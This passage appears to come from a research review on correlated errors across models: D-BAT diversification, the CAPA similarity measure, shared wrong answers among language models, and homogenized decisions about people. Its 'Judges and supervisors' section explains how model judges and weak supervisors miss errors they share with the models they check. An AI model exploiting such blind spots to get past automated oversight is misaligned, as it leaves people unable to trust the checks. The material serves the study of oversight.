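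Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use unlabelled images from changed conditions during training. Their method, D-BAT, trains one model in the usual way, then trains another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. For two labels, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

−log(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that one model gives to the two labels, and q₁ and q₂ those of the other. If both models give "waterbird" 90%, the penalty is −log(0.18), or about 1.7. If one gives it 90% and the other 10%, the penalty is about 0.2.

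| Dataset | One standard model | Better D-BAT model | Two standard models combined | Two D-BAT models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matches the label in training | 12.3% | 90.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Cancer in tissue images, new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.9% | 91.9% |
| Same, unlabelled images from other hospitals | 80.3% | 88.8% | 80.9% | 85.9% |

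In the first three rows, the unlabelled images came from the test conditions. Combining two standard models barely improved results on the tissue images and didn't improve them on Waterbirds. The better D-BAT model did better alone than combined with its partner, as one would expect if the partner still used the shortcut. The pair's combined confidence drops where the two models disagree, so it can also be used as a warning signal.

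Disagreement on the unlabelled images doesn't guarantee that the new model has found a better feature. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the new model can learn that difference instead. D-BAT also penalizes a model that looks only at the bird for agreeing with the background rule, which it should do on half of the Waterbirds test images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared D-BAT with a similar method, DivDis, and found that neither was best in every case and that the performance of both depends heavily on how often the cue and the core feature agree in the unlabelled data.

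### Correlated errors among language models

For language models, researchers mostly measure whether errors coincide on existing benchmarks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapted error consistency to multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give each option.

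The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) · (average of 1/(number of options − 1))

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer.

Suppose two models are always certain of their answers and each is right on 70 of 100 four-option questions. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they give the same wrong answer on all 20, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.58. If their wrong answers differ on all 20, CAPA is 0.17. Error consistency is 0.52 in both cases.

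Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and a preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to increase diversity.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion from larger samples. On a leaderboard with 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. On another with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33%. One Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the test questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Neither company has announced a connection between the two models.

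In a regression, two models on the larger leaderboard agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. Architecture here means the specific design of a language model, a finer distinction than transformer or convolutional. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, whereas two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. Using models from different companies therefore removes only part of the correlation.

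Studies from 2026 also mostly find high error correlations, but they disagree about the role of model families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate unknown quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less affected by extreme values. Models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than other models. In four analyses, combining the models reduced their shared bias by a factor of 1.00 to 1.65, compared with the 2.8 to 3.9 expected if their errors were independent.

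*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the variance formula, averaging three such forecasters reduces error variance about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because weaker models could also have lowered the vote's score.

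Greater accuracy does not always bring more similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored ten models on 62 tasks. One group had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, the two highest-scoring models, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, so the correlation is low even at the upper end.

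### Judges and supervisors

When one model reviews another, it is likely to miss the errors they share. Two models from the voting example could be paired this way, with one answering and the other accepting any answer that matches its own. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would accept 6% of the wrong answers. Because both models follow the shortcut, it accepts 36%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how shared errors affect benchmark grading when one model's answers replace the answer key. The model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their errors as correct when it had made the same ones. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

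Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions. They measured the similarity between each judge and each judged model separately, on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy accounts for part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

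Excluding a judge from the ranking, or choosing one from another company, is not enough to make it neutral. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a reviewer from Google's Gemma family shared no fewer errors with a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family than a Qwen reviewer did. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the Gemma judge had the most similar errors of any two different models. Across six configurations, replacing the judge's verdicts with the combined system's helped most (10.0 points) where error consistency between them was lowest (0.34), and least (3.0 points) where it was highest (0.65). Six configurations are too few to establish a rule.

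Agreement among several models is also poor evidence that an answer is safe to use. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) combined models in groups of three to answer medical questions. Many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous, so a rule that sent only split votes to a doctor would have missed them.

Similarity between models also matters when one trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model that has learned a task labels examples for a larger one, which often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues tested this on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors. The larger models gained less on tasks where their errors were already similar to the supervisor's. The correlation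 between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy.

Part of the gain came from what only the supervisor had learned. The researchers also trained each larger model on the correct labels. On test questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right, the version trained by the supervisor was right 42% of the time. If supervisor and student follow the same shortcut, the supervisor's labels will mostly repeat the student's own mistakes on examples where the shortcut conflicts with the correct answer. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlational, and that testing for a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

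### When many systems fail the same people

Shared errors can also harm people who deal with several organizations. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when competing organizations all adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would use alone. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked instead at the person on the receiving end, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They measure this with a ratio:

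homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

Independent systems would produce a value of 1. Suppose the three models from the voting example each make a decision about the same people. All three are wrong about 1.4% of them. If their errors were independent, that share would be 0.02%, so the ratio is about 61.

On three datasets used to study fairness, Bommasani and colleagues found that training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio, usually more for individuals than for racial groups. Building systems on the same pretrained model had mixed effects. For both images and text, training only a new linear layer on top of the shared model consistently gave more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning that model.

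*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, whereas independent random rankings would leave out 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models may have agreed on them without sharing an error. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

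### How much of the correlation comes from shortcuts

Shortcuts are only one possible cause of these correlations. Hard questions, faulty labels and shared training data can also make models err together, and the benchmark studies didn't test whether models agreed less when a cue was changed.

Difficulty seems to explain a modest part of the correlation. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, and in *Response drift across frontier large language models* the correlation within the similar group fell only from 0.90 to 0.84 after controlling for difficulty. In forecasting, a surprising event produces the same error in everyone who didn't expect it, but the much lower correlations for people suggest that surprise is not the main reason for a correlation of 0.77.

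Faulty labels also look like a minor cause in the one study that checked them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of its reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by 5.3%. Labels could matter more for stronger models. If 3 of 100 labels are wrong and capable models answer those questions correctly, the faulty labels account for 7.5% of the errors of a model marked wrong on 40 questions, but 30% for a model marked wrong on 10. The errors of accurate models would then look more alike even if the models shared no weakness.

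Some wrong options attract nearly every model. CAPA treats all wrong options as equally likely by chance, so it counts agreement on such an option as similarity between two models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating the expected agreement from all the other models in the sample. But this baseline could also remove the effect of a real shortcut, since a cue that misleads every model produces the same kind of agreement.

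Shared training data probably contributes a good deal to shared errors. Image models' errors varied most when the models were trained on different datasets, and shared data made outcomes more homogeneous in the fairness experiments. Model family had only a weak effect in two of the 2026 studies, which suggests a cause common to all the models, perhaps overlapping web text or the questions themselves. Shared data can also be the source of a shortcut, so the contributions of these two causes overlap and can't simply be added together.

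There is no reliable estimate of how much of the correlation between models' errors is due to shortcuts. The best evidence that models from different companies share a shortcut comes from the tests with altered animals and logos. To measure how much a shortcut contributes, researchers could give several models the same questions with and without the suspected cue and compare the error correlations.
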